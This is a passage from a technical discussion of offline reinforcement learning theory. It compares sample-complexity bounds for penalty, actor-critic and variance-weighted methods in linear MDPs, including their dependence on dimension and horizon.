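Here $\lVert\phi\rVert_{M}=\sqrt{\phi^\top M\phi}$, $\Lambda_h$ is the matrix of logged features, and $\Lambda_h^\sigma$ weights each sample by its inverse variance. The upper and lower bounds of Jin and colleagues differ by a factor of $dH$ in the error, or $d^2H^2$ in the sample size, which is $10^4$ in the instance. Those of Xiong and colleagues match up to logarithmic factors, but only for large datasets. Their lower bound holds from about $d^4$ trajectories, which is $10^4$ in the instance, and their upper bound from about $d^2H^6/\lambda$, which is at least $10^9$.

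This match doesn't prove that $Cd^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ is the minimum sample size. The second factor of $d$ comes from replacing the average norm by its largest possible value for a given $C$, and the hardest problems may not attain that value. The actor-critic bound shows that one factor of $d$ is enough when the number of actions is finite, but it has an extra factor of $H$, so neither method achieves $CdH^3/\varepsilon^2$.

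If there are only $M$ distinct feature vectors, Xiong and colleagues replace the factor $\sqrt d$ in the error bar with $\sqrt{\log M}$, up to smaller logarithmic terms. The sample size with equal weights then becomes $CdH^4\log M/\varepsilon^2$. For a million feature vectors, $\log M$ is about 14, so this reduces the sample size by a factor of about 70 when $d=1{,}000$ but doesn't reduce it when $d=10$.

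### Why averaging the features first can save a factor of √d

The actor-critic bound contains the norm of the comparator's average feature, while the penalty method's bound contains the average of the norms. Suppose the comparator visits $d$ orthogonal unit features $e_1,\dots,e_d$ equally often, and the data come from the comparator. The covariance is then $\Sigma=I/d$. Each feature has norm

$$\sqrt{e_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}e_i}=\sqrt d,$$

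so the average of the norms is $\sqrt d$. The average feature has all its entries equal to $1/d$, and its norm is

$$\sqrt{d\sum_{i=1}^d\frac1{d^2}}=1.$$

For $d=10$, the norms are 3.2 and 1, and the required sample sizes differ by a factor of 10.

The reason is that independent errors partly cancel. Each direction has $n/d$ samples, so its estimate has an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, but the average of $d$ such estimates has an error of order only $1/\sqrt n$. The actor-critic method is pessimistic about the value of the start state, which depends on this average. The penalty method instead subtracts an error bar of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ at every state-action pair before any averaging, and these subtractions can't cancel because they all have the same sign.

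If the comparator visits only one feature vector at each step, there is no saving, because the norm of the average feature equals the average of the norms. In a linear MDP with data from the comparator, the saving is at most a factor of $\sqrt d$. The transition probabilities sum to one, so some vector $v$ satisfies $\phi^\top v=1$ for every feature vector $\phi$. The norm of the average feature is therefore at least 1, while the average of the norms is at most $\sqrt d$.

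By the same inequality, the lower bound of Xiong and colleagues is stronger than that of Yin and colleagues, which uses the average feature. The stronger lower bound doesn't contradict the actor-critic bound, because the hardest problems may be ones in which the two norms are close.

### Powers of the horizon

Sample complexity must grow at least as $H^3$ when the dynamics can change from step to step. Tabular methods achieve this rate, as does variance weighting in linear MDPs once the dataset passes the threshold. The bound for fitted Q-iteration grows as $H^4$. The best rate for tabular MDPs with all-policy coverage is $H^3$, so the fourth factor may come from an analysis that assumes the targets have the largest possible variance at every step.

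The fourth factor in the actor-critic bound has a different explanation. That bound uses $m_\pi$, which can be much smaller than $C_\pi$. In the process with decision states, the comparator reaches each decision so rarely that $m_\pi$ is only of order $1+C/H$. If $C$ is at least $H$, the lower bound $CdH^3/\varepsilon^2$ is therefore of the same order as

$$\frac{m_\pi dH^4}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is the actor-critic bound. So $H^4$ is necessary when $m_\pi$ measures coverage, even though $H^3$ may be enough when $C_\pi$ does. Setting both coefficients to 10, as in the instance, makes the actor-critic method look worse than it would on such problems.

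The largest gap is under all-policy realizability, where the 2024, 2025 and 2026 bounds for optimization all contain $H^7$. At least two of these factors of $H$ look avoidable, since a different choice of regression accuracy in Zheng's proof would give $H^5$. One of the remaining factors comes from using fresh trajectories for each regression, as in the split-data version of the penalty method. In linear MDPs, Xiong and colleagues avoid that factor by comparing the value estimate with the fixed function $V^*$. Their argument relies on linear transitions and on coverage of every feature direction, so it doesn't directly apply to Zheng's algorithm.
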